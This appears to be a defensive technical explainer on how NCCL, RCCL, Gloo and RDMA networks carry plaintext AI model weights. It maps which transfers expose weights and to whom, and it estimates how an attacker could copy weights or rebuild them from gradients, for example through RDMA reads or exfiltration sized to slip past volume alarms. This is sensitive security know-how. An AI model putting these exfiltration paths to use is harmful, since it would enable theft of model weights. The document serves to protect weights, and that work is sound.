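# How collective communication libraries and RDMA networks handle plaintext model weights

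## How weights travel between GPUs and what RDMA does

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model means multiplying its input by them, layer after layer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware without paying for the training and without the developer's usage limits or external safety filters.

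A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted on disk, but graphics processing units (GPUs) need them in plaintext, meaning unencrypted and readable by whatever holds them. A large model occupies many GPUs, often in several machines, so pieces of the model and numbers computed from them cross cables and network equipment while the model trains or answers requests. Collective communication libraries organise this traffic. On fast networks they commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's processor handling the data. Much of RDMA's speed comes from bypassing the operating system, where many of the usual security tools run.

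### Why the pieces have to move

The simplest reason to split a model across GPUs is that it may not fit in one GPU's memory. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold at most a tenth of that, and it also needs room for intermediate results. The developer therefore cuts the weights into shards, one per GPU.

A GPU with a quarter of a layer's weights can compute only its own part of the layer's output, so to get the full output it needs either the other GPUs' results or their weights. During training, each GPU also typically works on different examples and computes its own gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to each weight in one training step. Copies of the same weight must change by the same amount, so the GPUs have to add their gradients together before any of them updates its weights.

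Programs do most of these exchanges using a few standard patterns called collective operations, in which every GPU in a group takes part. The table shows the four common ones on four GPUs. Each GPU starts with a list of four numbers, and the lists differ by factors of ten so that each GPU's contribution to a sum is easy to see.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
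| Broadcast from GPU 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All-reduce | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| Reduce-scatter | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| All-gather, applied to the reduce-scatter row | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |

Broadcast copies one GPU's data to every GPU. All-reduce combines the GPUs' numbers position by position, here by adding, and gives every GPU the full result. Reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each GPU with one block of the result. All-gather collects the blocks without doing any arithmetic and gives every GPU the complete set. Reduce-scatter followed by all-gather, the last two rows, gives the same result as all-reduce, which NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* states as a general rule. AMD's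 *Collective Operations* describes a few more patterns, including gather, which collects every GPU's block on a single GPU, and scatter, which distributes blocks from a single GPU.

All-gather is the operation that matters most for protecting weights. If the four blocks were shards of a model, each GPU would hold a quarter of the model before the operation and all of it afterwards, so an attacker who controlled any one of the four GPUs would have the whole model.

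*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's library runs an all-reduce with the GPUs in a ring, each sending only to its neighbour. In the example, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds 10 and sends 11 to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds 100 and sends 111 to GPU 3, which adds 1000 to get the total, 1111. The total then goes round the ring to GPUs 0, 1 and 2, which copy it. With k GPUs this takes 2k − 1 steps, so seven here. The other three positions are summed at the same time, starting from other GPUs.

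An all-gather in a ring of k GPUs is the copying half of a ring all-reduce, and each block makes k − 1 hops. In a ring of four, the link from GPU 0 to GPU 1 carries the blocks of GPUs 0, 3 and 2, in that order, but not GPU 1's own block. A listener on that cable would therefore collect three quarters of the gathered data, and in general the share is (k − 1)/k. Real traffic is messier because NCCL splits each operation into several channels, which can leave a machine through different network cards. Even so, one can't assume that a link carries only one GPU's shard.

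AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* describes process groups, subsets of GPUs that run a collective among themselves, so not every GPU in a job exchanges data with every other. For instance, a group may contain only the GPUs that share the pieces of one layer.

### Links inside a machine and between machines

Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over PCIe, the general-purpose bus that connects a computer's devices, or over faster dedicated links (NVLink on NVIDIA hardware, xGMI on AMD's). NVIDIA's rack-sized systems also extend NVLink across several servers. Otherwise, data travels between servers through a network interface card (NIC) and over a network that uses ordinary TCP/IP, InfiniBand or RoCE.

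InfiniBand is a network technology with its own cards, switches and cables. A central controller, the subnet manager, discovers devices, assigns their addresses and sets the routes. It can also divide the network into partitions, and the hardware drops packets that do not belong to the receiver's partition. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries the InfiniBand transport over Ethernet. The two share a programming interface, as NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide* explains, but not the lower layers. Ethernet has no subnet manager, so RoCE operators must use Ethernet's own tools to separate customers.

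### An ordinary send

When a program sends data over TCP/IP, the kernel (the core of the operating system) copies the bytes from the program's memory into its own buffer, cuts them into packets and passes these to the NIC. The receiving kernel collects the packets in its own buffer and copies the contents to the receiving program. According to NVIDIA, every operation therefore involves the operating system and requires copying at both ends.

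The copies take time and processor cycles. They also pass all the data through the kernel, where Linux firewalls, packet capture, per-process traffic accounting and network-layer encryption such as IPsec act on it.

### An RDMA write

RDMA has a set-up phase, which involves the kernel, and a data phase, which bypasses it. Programs control both phases through verbs, the programming interface for giving RDMA work to a NIC. On Linux, the usual verbs library is libibverbs.

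| Step | What happens | Does the kernel take part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create the objects | The program asks for a protection domain and a queue pair | Yes |
| Register memory | The kernel pins the memory in place, and the program receives two keys for it | Yes |
| Connect | Both sides bring their queue pairs into a ready state, each pointing at the other | Yes |
| Exchange address and key | The receiving program tells the sender where to write and with which key | Only if the message goes over an ordinary socket |
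| Post the work | The sender puts a write request in its queue and signals the NIC | No |
| Move the data | The sender's NIC reads the memory and sends packets, and the receiver's NIC writes them into place | No |

A queue pair is one endpoint of an RDMA connection and consists of a send queue and a receive queue. NVIDIA compares it to a socket. In the common "reliable connection" mode, each queue pair has exactly one partner. A memory region is a stretch of memory that the program has registered with the NIC. According to Barak's *ibv_reg_mr(3)* (2006), the Linux manual page for registration, the program specifies a protection domain, a start address, a length and a list of permissions. Local reading is always allowed, but the program must enable remote reading and remote writing separately, so a buffer that only receives data never needs to be remotely readable.

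Registration returns a local key, which the program uses in its own requests, and a remote key, or rkey. The rkey is a 32-bit number that a remote machine must present with every read or write. Verbs doesn't specify how to share the rkey, so applications can send it by any method. Hu and colleagues found that in NCCL 2.19.1, the receiver uses a small RDMA write to send its buffer's address and rkeys to the sender.

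The kernel is left out of the last two steps by design. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access*, programs create and destroy resources through a kernel device file, but they typically perform data operations by writing directly to hardware registers mapped into their memory, "with no system call or context switch into the kernel". Engineers call this kernel bypass. The kernel still tracks which process owns which queue pairs and memory regions, prevents processes from accessing each other's, and cleans up when a process exits. It can therefore detect that a process has registered 4 GB of memory and opened a connection, but not what the process then sends.

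A plain RDMA write puts data in remote memory without notifying the program there, so NCCL follows its bulk writes with a "write with immediate", a variant that also delivers a small notification. In an RDMA read, the caller gives a remote address and an rkey, and the remote NIC sends back the contents. NVIDIA describes reads as happening "with no notification whatsoever to the remote host". This is a concern for weights because anyone with a working connection and the address and rkey of a region that permits remote reading can copy that region, and no software on the machine that holds it takes part in the transfer.

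If the registered memory is on a GPU, the NIC can read and write it directly, so the data also skips the machine's main memory. This technique is called GPUDirect RDMA.

### What the NIC checks

Because RDMA bypasses the kernel, the NIC has to reject invalid requests. It does this mainly through protection domains, which determine which queue pairs may use which memory regions. If a request arrives on a queue pair in one domain with an rkey from another, the NIC rejects it, even if the rkey is genuine. A program that serves two customers can therefore give each its own domain, so that a key leaked from one won't work on the other's connection.

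NVIDIA writes in its InfiniBand security overview that this check is built into the adapter's silicon and that nobody can disable it, even with root (full administrator) access to the host. This protection covers only requests that come in from the network. Someone with root on the machine that holds the weights can still get them in other ways, such as reading the process's memory or starting a process that registers its own memory.

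The same overview describes the keys as access tokens that play no part in any cryptographic operation. The rkey and the data both travel in the packet, and any device along the way can read them unless something else encrypts them. The NIC checks whether the rkey matches but cannot tell how the sender obtained it.

### NCCL, RCCL and Gloo

Few developers write verbs code themselves. They usually use a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building and training models. The framework calls a collective communication library, which picks the route and does the RDMA work.

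NCCL (pronounced "nickel") is NVIDIA's communication library for its GPUs. NVIDIA's *NCCL* page lists support for all-reduce, all-gather, reduce, broadcast, reduce-scatter and free-form send and receive, over PCIe, NVLink, InfiniBand verbs or TCP/IP sockets. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017, last updated June 2026) gives NCCL as the default for distributed training on NVIDIA GPUs. The source code is public, and large companies also run altered versions. Meta has its own extension, NCCLX, with a separately written transport layer alongside NVIDIA's. PyTorch's *torchcomms* announcement states that all of Meta's generative AI services run on NCCLX, including training and inference for Llama 3 and Llama 4. Finding "NCCL" in an inventory therefore does not establish whose code moves the weights.

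RCCL is AMD's counterpart to NCCL for AMD GPUs. According to AMD's *What is RCCL?*, it uses PCIe and xGMI within a machine and InfiniBand, RoCE or TCP/IP between machines. According to AMD's *RCCL documentation*, the code is in a larger public repository with other parts of AMD's GPU software. RCCL follows NCCL so closely that its functions have the same names, and its manual still uses the term "CUDA devices", after NVIDIA's programming platform. PyTorch has supported AMD GPUs through the component named after NCCL, so a configuration file or log containing "nccl" may come from a cluster with no NVIDIA GPUs.

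PyTorch uses Gloo by default for data in ordinary memory, and the torchcomms announcement lists its main uses as moving metadata between machines and running tests. Gloo began at Facebook, and its repository now belongs to the PyTorch organisation. The index Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's latest code change in December 2025. An undated, unofficial mirror of the *Gloo* page describes the library as feature complete and in maintenance-only mode, which fits the slow pace of changes, though a mirror is weak evidence.

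Sources conflict on whether Gloo can use RDMA. PyTorch's general documentation recommends NCCL on InfiniBand machines as the only backend that supports InfiniBand or GPUDirect. However, the README in Debian's *Gloo* package, built from code of September 2025, describes an InfiniBand and RoCE transport that can use GPUDirect, and the torchcomms announcement lists InfiniBand among Gloo's newer features. The README comes with the code and the PyTorch recommendation looks outdated, so Gloo can probably use RDMA if it is built and configured to do so. Most PyTorch installations on Linux include Gloo, even if nobody intends to use it.

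### Who might take the weights

Five kinds of attacker matter on this path, and they differ mainly in where they stand.

- A compromised process on a participating machine. A tampered software package inside the training job is the obvious example. It runs with the job's own rights, so it may see the weights in memory, learn the rkeys and post RDMA work like any legitimate part of the program.
- Another tenant of the same network, meaning a customer whose machines share switches, or even NICs, with the victim's. Tenants who rent whole machines usually have root on them and can send whatever packets their NIC allows. NVIDIA offers an adapter setting for this case that stops a host from sending subnet-management packets, so that a tenant cannot pose as the subnet manager.
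- A malicious or compromised network device. NICs and switches handle the packets in plaintext as a matter of course. NVIDIA also warns that a compromised adapter can give the subnet manager a false identity, or claim to be a switch.
- The machine's operator: a cloud provider, or an administrator who works for one. The operator controls the host's kernel, its firmware and the network's management. NVIDIA's overview relies on the cloud provider to define the partitions and keep the list of permitted devices, so its protections do not help against a dishonest one.
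- Someone with physical access, who can tap a cable, plug a device into a slot or probe the memory.

Attackers rarely stop at the first access they gain. An attacker who compromises a process and gains root on its machine has most of the operator's powers over that machine. If they can rewrite the NIC's firmware, they control a network device as well.

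## Find which transfers carry weights

A training or serving job sends four kinds of data between machines: weights, gradients, activations and cached context. Activations are the numbers that one layer computes and passes to the next. Cached context, or the KV cache, is what an inference machine stores about a conversation to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new word.

An all-gather can carry weights in one job and activations in another, so the type of operation is not enough to identify weight transfers. The best place to start is the job's parallelism settings, which determine how the job splits the model. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia et al., 2026) lists five kinds of parallelism for training (data, tensor, pipeline, sequence and expert), plus the sharding of the training state. Large jobs usually combine several of these, so one machine may send weights and activations through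 the same network cards within the same second.

### Start-up and plain data parallelism

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole model and works on different examples. The copies must start out identical, so one GPU typically broadcasts its weights to the others when the job starts or restarts. After that, the GPUs only all-reduce their gradients.

The weights cross the network once each time the job starts, although every GPU keeps a complete plaintext copy for as long as the job runs. If each machine reads the model from shared storage instead, the weights travel over the storage network, and a list of NCCL traffic will not include them. Checkpoints, the copies that a job saves as it trains, also travel over the storage network and will be missing from that list.

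### Sharded training

Sharded training makes weights a permanent part of the traffic. The two best-known forms are ZeRO-3, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, and FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), PyTorch's version of the same idea. Each GPU permanently stores only its own shard of every layer, and the GPUs rebuild each layer when they need it:

1. Before computing a layer, the GPUs all-gather its shards, so each GPU briefly has the whole layer.
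2. Each GPU computes the layer's output on its own examples and then frees the other GPUs' shards.
3. On the way back through the layers, where training computes the gradients, the GPUs normally gather each layer a second time.
4. The GPUs reduce-scatter the layer's gradients, so each GPU gets the summed gradient for its own shard and updates only that shard. According to LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025), this happens right after the gradient calculation, and the full gradients are then released.

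Every GPU receives every layer in every training step, though none holds the full model in memory at once. A compromised process on any GPU could copy the layers as they arrive and have the whole model after a single pass.

### A worked example with 70 billion weights

Consider a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB, trained on 64 GPUs in 8 machines. Assume the following:

- All 64 GPUs form one sharding group.
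- NCCL runs the all-gather in rings that go through all eight GPUs of one machine before moving to the next machine.
- Each machine has eight 400 Gb/s ports, each of which carries 50 GB/s, and the rings spread their traffic evenly over them.
- The ports run at full speed, and nothing compresses the data.

Each GPU stores 140 / 64 = 2.19 GB of weights. Over one pass through the layers, it receives the other 63 shards, totaling 137.8 GB. As in the ring of four GPUs, each link carries all the shards but one, so the hop from one machine to the next also carries 137.8 GB. Every machine sends nearly a full copy of the model in each pass. Across eight ports with a combined rate of 400 GB/s, this takes 137.8 / 400 = 0.34 seconds, and each port carries about 17 GB.

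The second gather doubles the weight traffic. If the gradients also take 2 bytes each, they add another 137.8 GB, so each machine sends about 413 GB in a full training step, two thirds of it weights.

The ring accounts for only a small part of this. With any other algorithm, a machine that starts with an eighth of the model still has to receive the other 122.5 GB. A developer could avoid this by keeping each sharding group inside one machine, where the all-gathers would use NVLink, but this model wouldn't fit. Training commonly stores 12 bytes per weight (a 4-byte master copy and two 4-byte numbers for the optimizer, which updates the weights), or 105 GB on each of eight GPUs before counting anything else.

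An attacker who already had all 140 GB on one machine could send it out through a single 50 GB/s port in 2.8 seconds. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports that each network card reached about 45 of its 50 GB/s. At that speed, the transfer would take 3.1 seconds. The stolen copy would be about a third of what the machine normally sends in one training step, so an alarm based on volume alone could easily miss it.

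### Traffic that leaves the weights in place

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs compute partial outputs and combine them with an all-reduce or an all-gather, while the weights stay where they are. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a run of consecutive layers and sends its output to the next group. During training, activation gradients travel the other way. They measure how the loss, the error that training reduces, would change if a layer's output changed, and they can't be applied to the weights directly.

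Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. In Perplexity's system, described in *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the GPUs first exchange lists of which tokens go to which experts, then send the tokens' activations to the GPUs that hold those experts, and finally collect the results. The experts' weights do not move, except during expert load balancing, when an inference system copies busy experts to other GPUs while it is running. An inventory should list these copies separately because they put weights on a path that otherwise carries only activations.

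Cached context crosses the network when one set of machines processes the prompts and another generates the answers. In the Perplexity system, the machine that processes the prompt writes the cache into the other machine's GPU memory one layer at a time, in 32 KB pages that each cover 128 tokens.

Activations and cached context mostly expose what users typed and what the model answered, but activations also reveal something about the weights. An observer who saw the input and output of a single matrix multiplication for enough different inputs could solve for the matrix. In practice, several operations usually lie between the points where data crosses the network, so an observer would more likely have to train an approximate copy.

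### New weights for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, some GPUs (the rollout machines) run the model to produce answers, and others (the trainers) update the weights based on how good the answers were. The trainers then have to send the new weights to the rollout machines. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that this happens every few minutes to tens of minutes. A job that did this every five minutes would send out its weights 288 times a day. Jiang and colleagues found that GPUs in a production job at Meta spent up to 27% of the running time waiting for weight transfers, so companies have a strong commercial incentive to speed up these transfers.

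The standard way to send weights from trainers to inference workers is an NCCL broadcast. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trainers all-gather each part of the model and broadcast it to every inference worker. Every inference GPU therefore receives the whole model, though if eight workers share a model, each keeps only an eighth and discards the rest.

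Newer systems instead use point-to-point RDMA to send each GPU roughly the shard it needs, which is faster and exposes fewer of the weights to each receiver. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares the two methods on SGLang, an open-source inference engine. The table gives times for several systems. Kimi K2 is an open model with about a trillion weights.

| Source | Weights moved | Sender and receiver | RDMA time | NCCL broadcast on the same setup |
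| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licker and colleagues | Kimi K2, converted from 2 bytes to 1 on the way | 256 GPUs to 128 GPUs | 1.2 s | Not measured |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2, about 1 TB | 32 machines to 32 machines | 7.2 s | 53.3 s |
| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2, about 2 TB | 32 machines to 16 machines | 7.5 s | Not measured |
| Prime Intellect | GLM-5.2, 1.6 TB | 8 machines to 4 machines | 3.9 s | 86.1 s |
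| Ye and colleagues | Dummy model with 1 trillion weights | 768 GPUs to 256 GPUs | 3.1 s (mean) | 5.3 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, 61 GB | 2 machines to 2 machines | 0.18 s | 3.57 s |

These figures come from the systems' own developers, and the rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Prime Intellect's 3.9 seconds includes pausing the inference engine and converting the weights to a smaller number format. Point-to-point transfer isn't always faster than broadcast. LMSYS measured almost no difference for a model with 9 billion weights and a slowdown for one with 30 billion, so there is good reason to keep using broadcast for small jobs.

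Jiang and colleagues give a lower bound for the transfer time, which is the larger of two numbers: the model's size divided by the trainers' total sending bandwidth, and the amount of data one receiving machine needs divided by that machine's bandwidth. In the 70-billion example, eight trainer machines could send one copy in 0.04 seconds, but a machine that needs the whole model would take 0.35 seconds to receive it.

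#### Which memory the transfer exposes

The direction of the transfer determines which memory must be open to other machines. The systems from Perplexity, LMSYS and Meta write the weights into the inference GPUs' memory, which must therefore accept remote writes. In TensorHub, Prime Intellect's system and the open-source inference engine vLLM, the receiver reads the weights from the sender, so the sender's memory must allow remote reads. Remote reads are more worrying for weights because the sender's software takes no part in them.

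These systems also differ in how much memory they expose to the network. vLLM packs weights into a registered buffer a piece at a time, while TensorHub lets other machines read the weights a GPU is using for inference.

Several designs also leave extra plaintext copies in host memory. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training machine copies the full model into a buffer managed by a separate process, and inference machines fetch it from there. The LMSYS design keeps about 32 GB of weights in host memory for each training GPU. WeightBridge doesn't require host memory, but its asynchronous modes put weights there so the GPUs can keep working during the transfer. Someone with root on a host can access the copies in its memory without using a GPU.

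An inventory that covers only NCCL, RCCL and Gloo will miss most of this traffic. WeightBridge and TensorHub use the Mooncake library for RDMA transfers, and Prime Intellect and the vLLM engine use NVIDIA's NIXL. The same update often still uses the older libraries, though. The Perplexity system rebuilds full weights from FSDP shards on the trainers before it sends them, and it uses Gloo only to synchronise the machines.

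### Weights copied between inference machines

An operator who adds an inference machine can copy the weights from a running one instead of loading them from disk. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) reports that this cut the loading time of DeepSeek-R1 from several minutes to "mere seconds". NVIDIA reports that its ModelExpress software copies the weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, along with some compiled code, from a serving machine to a new one in under 10 seconds.

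TensorHub combines both uses. Any machine that has the current weights can supply them to the others, including rented machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. For a model with 260 billion weights, new machines got their copy in about 1.5 seconds. When a group of machines is in a different data centre, the first one fetches the weights over TCP and the rest copy them locally by RDMA. ByteDance uses the system in production, so the set of machines holding plaintext weights can change during a job, and the weights can leave the data centre during normal operation.

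This means that anyone who registers a new inference machine effectively receives the model, unless something checks the machine's identity first. Inference weights are also an easier target than training weights in one respect. Training weights keep changing and stay on a few closely managed clusters, while a finished model sits unchanged on many machines for long periods (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*).

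### When gradients are as sensitive as weights

Someone who knows the starting weights and sees every change can work out the final weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. If a weight starts at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the next three gradients are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the weight goes to 0.48, then 0.49, then 0.46. Anyone who has the starting weight, the learning rate and the gradients can do this calculation without having the training data or running the model.

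Large models usually train with a more complicated rule, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero and depend only on the gradients and the optimizer's settings. So anyone with the starting weights, those settings and every reduced gradient (the sum or average over all GPUs) can reproduce the later weights, up to small rounding differences.

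This matters most for plain data parallelism, where an attacker who taps the network after start-up sees gradients but no weights. The starting weights may not be secret. If a company is fine-tuning an open model, they are public, and if training began from random weights, anyone with the code and random seed can reproduce them.

How much a tap reveals depends on the operation. In a ring all-reduce, the finished sums travel from GPU to GPU, so one link carries every finished block except the one the receiving GPU completed itself, which another link in the ring carries. In a ring reduce-scatter, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the last GPU adds its own gradient and keeps the result, so even someone tapping every cable gets only incomplete sums. This does little to protect sharded training, because the next all-gather sends out the updated weights.

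Several things can break the reconstruction:

- **Unknown starting weights.** Without them, the attacker learns only how far each weight moved. An attacker who starts listening partway through needs the weights at that point, and with Adam the running averages too.
- **Missed steps.** Each missed step leaves an error about the size of one update. The error doesn't snowball, because the later gradients still come from the real training run. With a few gaps the attacker gets a slightly wrong copy, and with long gaps probably a useless one.
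- **Missing blocks.** Adam updates each weight separately, so a missing block of gradients spoils only the weights in that block. This changes if the job scales all gradients by their combined size, a common step called gradient clipping, or uses an optimizer such as Muon, which processes each weight matrix as a whole.
- **Unknown settings.** The attacker needs the learning rate at every step, though published training recipes make good guesses possible.
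- **Volume.** The 70-billion model produces 140 GB of gradients per step, or 1.4 PB over 10,000 steps. An attacker would have to apply the updates near the tap rather than carry the recordings away.

This argument follows from the update rules but is not tested here on a large training run. It is still a good reason to protect gradients as strictly as weights if an attacker might have the starting weights.

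The same reasoning applies to systems that send only the weights that changed. AI Engineer's account of a talk at its 2026 World's Fair describes a proposal of this kind for reinforcement learning. It relies on the hypothesis that fewer than 1% of the weights, in the form the inference machines use, change between versions. The receiver must be able to rebuild the new version bit for bit from the old version and the changes, so anyone else who had both could do the same. These updates would be much smaller than a full copy and harder to identify by size.

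| Traffic | Content | Usual operation | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of data-parallel training | The whole model | Broadcast | Highest |
| Sharded training, forward and backward passes | Every layer's weights, in every step | All-gather | Highest |
| Reinforcement learning updates | The whole model or the receiver's shard | Broadcast, or RDMA reads and writes | Highest |
| Start of a new inference machine | The whole model or the receiver's shard | RDMA reads or writes | Highest |
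| Expert load balancing | The weights of the experts being copied | Point-to-point transfer | High, since it exposes part of the model |
| Updates with only the changed weights | New values or differences | Storage upload or point-to-point transfer | Same as weights if the attacker has the previous version |
| Data-parallel gradients | Finished sums for every weight | All-reduce | Same as weights if the attacker has the starting weights and the settings |
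| Sharded-training gradients | Incomplete sums, in a ring | Reduce-scatter | Lower on the wire, but the same job also sends its weights |
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | Activations, and their gradients in training | All-reduce, all-gather, send and receive | User data, and indirect information about the weights |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Activations and routing lists | All-to-all or RDMA writes | User data, and indirect information about the weights |
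| Cached context | Data computed from users' text | RDMA writes | User data |

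## Follow a transfer through NCCL, RCCL and Gloo

A training program calls an all-gather in one line, but the GPU, a CPU thread, the network card and any vendor libraries loaded in the process all help move the data. Several of them can read the weights or redirect them.

Suppose a ring all-gather passes 64 MiB of weights (about 33.5 million, at two bytes each) from a GPU on machine A to a GPU on machine B over InfiniBand. Hu and colleagues traced this path in the source code of NCCL 2.19.1, released in 2023. Several steps have changed since then, and NVIDIA had reached version 2.32 by 2026.

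### The processes find each other over TCP

Typically, each GPU has its own CPU process. One process creates an identifier for the group, and the program passes it to the others. Each process then calls NCCL with the identifier and its number in the group, called its rank. The processes use TCP sockets to exchange their addresses and details of their GPUs and network cards. No weights move yet, but this exchange determines which process is rank 1 and will therefore receive rank 0's data.

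NCCL chooses the network interface for these sockets unless the operator sets `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME`. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, the reference for NCCL's settings, NCCL gives priority to interfaces whose names start with "ib" and uses loopback and Docker interfaces only if there are no others. The start-up traffic can therefore run over a different network from the weights, such as a management network that many machines share. Since version 2.23, NCCL has had an option to move part of the start-up exchange onto the data network.

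These sockets have little protection. AMD's *Environment Variables*, RCCL's version of the same reference, describes a 64-bit number that the two ends of a connection use in their handshake, including on the sockets that set up InfiniBand connections. The initial exchange uses a separate number for each group. The 64-bit number guards against mistakes and can't serve as a password, because its default is built into the library and AMD suggests one value per job to reduce accidental mix-ups between jobs that share machines.

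NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.7* lists a fix for a bug in which an external TCP request could hang the proxy thread's service. The proxy thread is the CPU thread that handles network transfers. NVIDIA doesn't mention a leak, but a program outside the job could evidently reach that service.

### NCCL picks a protocol and a transport

During start-up, NCCL also detects how the GPUs, CPUs and network cards are connected. For each collective, it then picks an algorithm, such as a ring or a tree, and a number of channels, which are parallel lanes that each carry a different part of the data. It also picks a protocol, which determines how the GPU packs the data and signals that it is ready. The transport for each pair of GPUs determines whether data moves directly between them, through shared host memory, or over the network.

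Hu and colleagues give these default buffer sizes for version 2.19.1:

| Protocol | Typical use | Buffer per channel | One slot | Data in one slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Large messages | 4 MiB | 512 KiB | 512 KiB |
| LL ("low latency") | Small messages | 256 KiB | 32 KiB | 16 KiB |
| LL128 | Small messages, on suitable hardware | About 4,800 KiB | 600 KiB | 562.5 KiB |

NCCL normally divides each buffer into eight slots and fills them in rotation. The LL protocol sends a 4-byte flag with every 4 bytes of data, so half of each slot holds flags. LL128 sends 8 bytes of flags with every 120 bytes of data. NVIDIA's settings reference, which covers versions up to 2.29, still lists 4 MiB as the default buffer size.

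NCCL would normally send the example's 64 MiB with the Simple protocol. If it used eight channels, each channel would carry 8 MiB and fill its eight slots twice.

### The weights cross the network

In version 2.19.1, each slot of data goes through the following steps. A "GPU kernel" here is a program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.

1. A GPU kernel on machine A copies weights from the application's memory into a free slot of a staging buffer and signals that the slot is ready. With GPUDirect RDMA, this buffer is in GPU memory. Otherwise it is in host memory.
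2. The proxy thread on machine B sends a clear-to-send message, a tiny RDMA write that puts the address, rkeys and tag of B's own buffer into A's memory. It travels on a separate queue pair so that the bulk data does not hold it up.
3. The proxy thread on machine A, which runs inside the training process, matches the full slot with the clear-to-send message and posts one or more RDMA writes.
4. A's network card reads the slot and sends it. B's network card writes it into B's staging buffer.
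5. A's proxy thread posts a write with immediate, which notifies B that the data is complete. For small messages, this one operation also carries the data. For large messages on networks with adaptive routing, where packets can take different routes, a separate write with no data follows the bulk transfer.
6. The notification can arrive while some of the data is still crossing B's PCIe bus. B's proxy thread therefore issues a dummy RDMA read through a queue pair connected to itself. The read never leaves the machine, and by the time it finishes, the earlier writes have reached GPU memory. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.19.3* lists this flush as off by default on the H100 GPU.
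7. A GPU kernel on machine B copies the weights to their final place. In a ring, the same kernel also copies them into the staging buffer for the next GPU, unless B is the last stop.

On B, the same weights can therefore be in three places at once: the buffer they arrived in, their destination, and the buffer for the next hop. The staging buffers on A hold at most 32 MiB of the example's 64 MiB at any moment, but a program that kept reading those buffers would read all the weights in turn.

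| Stage | Where the plaintext lies | What could read or redirect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up exchange | Sending GPU only | A process that poses as a member of the group |
| Choice of route | Sending GPU only | Settings, configuration files and plugins, which can switch the job to a path through host memory |
| Copy into the staging buffer | Sending GPU, and host memory if the buffer is there | Any code in the sending process, and root on machine A |
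| Clear-to-send | No weights move | The receiving process, or a network device that alters the message |
| RDMA write | Staging buffers, both network cards, cables and switches | The proxy thread, the network library, and the firmware of every device on the path |
| Notification and flush | Receiving staging buffer | The receiving process, and root on machine B |
| Copy out | Receiving GPU, and host memory if the buffer is there | Any code in the receiving process, and root on machine B |

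A false clear-to-send message with a changed address could make the data land in the wrong part of B's memory, but it could not send the data to a third machine, because each of these queue pairs has exactly one partner. To send it there, an attacker would need a queue pair connected to the third machine, and code inside the training process can create one.

### When weights pass through host memory

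With RDMA between GPUs, it is easy to assume that weights never touch the host. In NCCL, they do in several common situations:

- The job uses TCP sockets, because the network card doesn't support RDMA or because someone has set `NCCL_IB_DISABLE`. NCCL copies the weights from the GPU to a buffer in host memory, and the operating system's kernel then handles them like any other network data. The receiving machine does the same in reverse.
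- NCCL picks the LL protocol. Its buffer is always in host memory because the proxy thread checks the flags there, which is much faster than checking them in GPU memory over PCIe. LL reaches only 25–50% of peak bandwidth, so NCCL rarely uses it for large pieces of a model, but a small set of weights can travel this way. For example, a vector of 4,096 weights at two bytes each takes up only 8 KiB.
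- The GPU and the network card are too far apart. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL uses GPUDirect RDMA only if both are on the same PCIe switch. NVIDIA's reference is less strict: `NCCL_NET_GDR_LEVEL` sets the maximum distance, and without it NCCL picks a limit to suit the machine.
- The sending machine has no NVLink. Since version 2.4.2, NCCL by default reads directly from GPU memory when sending only on NVLink systems. Elsewhere it copies the data to host memory first, because some PCIe systems are slightly faster that way. The receiving side can still use GPUDirect RDMA, so a check of incoming transfers alone would give the wrong answer.

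Since version 2.27, NCCL has by default used GPUDirect RDMA to send through a network card attached to the CPU if the CPU and GPU share a fast chip-to-chip link. The weights cross the CPU chip without being stored in host memory.

A troubleshooting step can also send weights through host memory. In its reference, AMD describes an experimental mode in which several ranks share one GPU. If a job hangs in this mode, AMD suggests setting `NCCL_NET_GDR_LEVEL` to `LOC`, which disables GPUDirect RDMA.

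### The CPU controls transfers it does not carry

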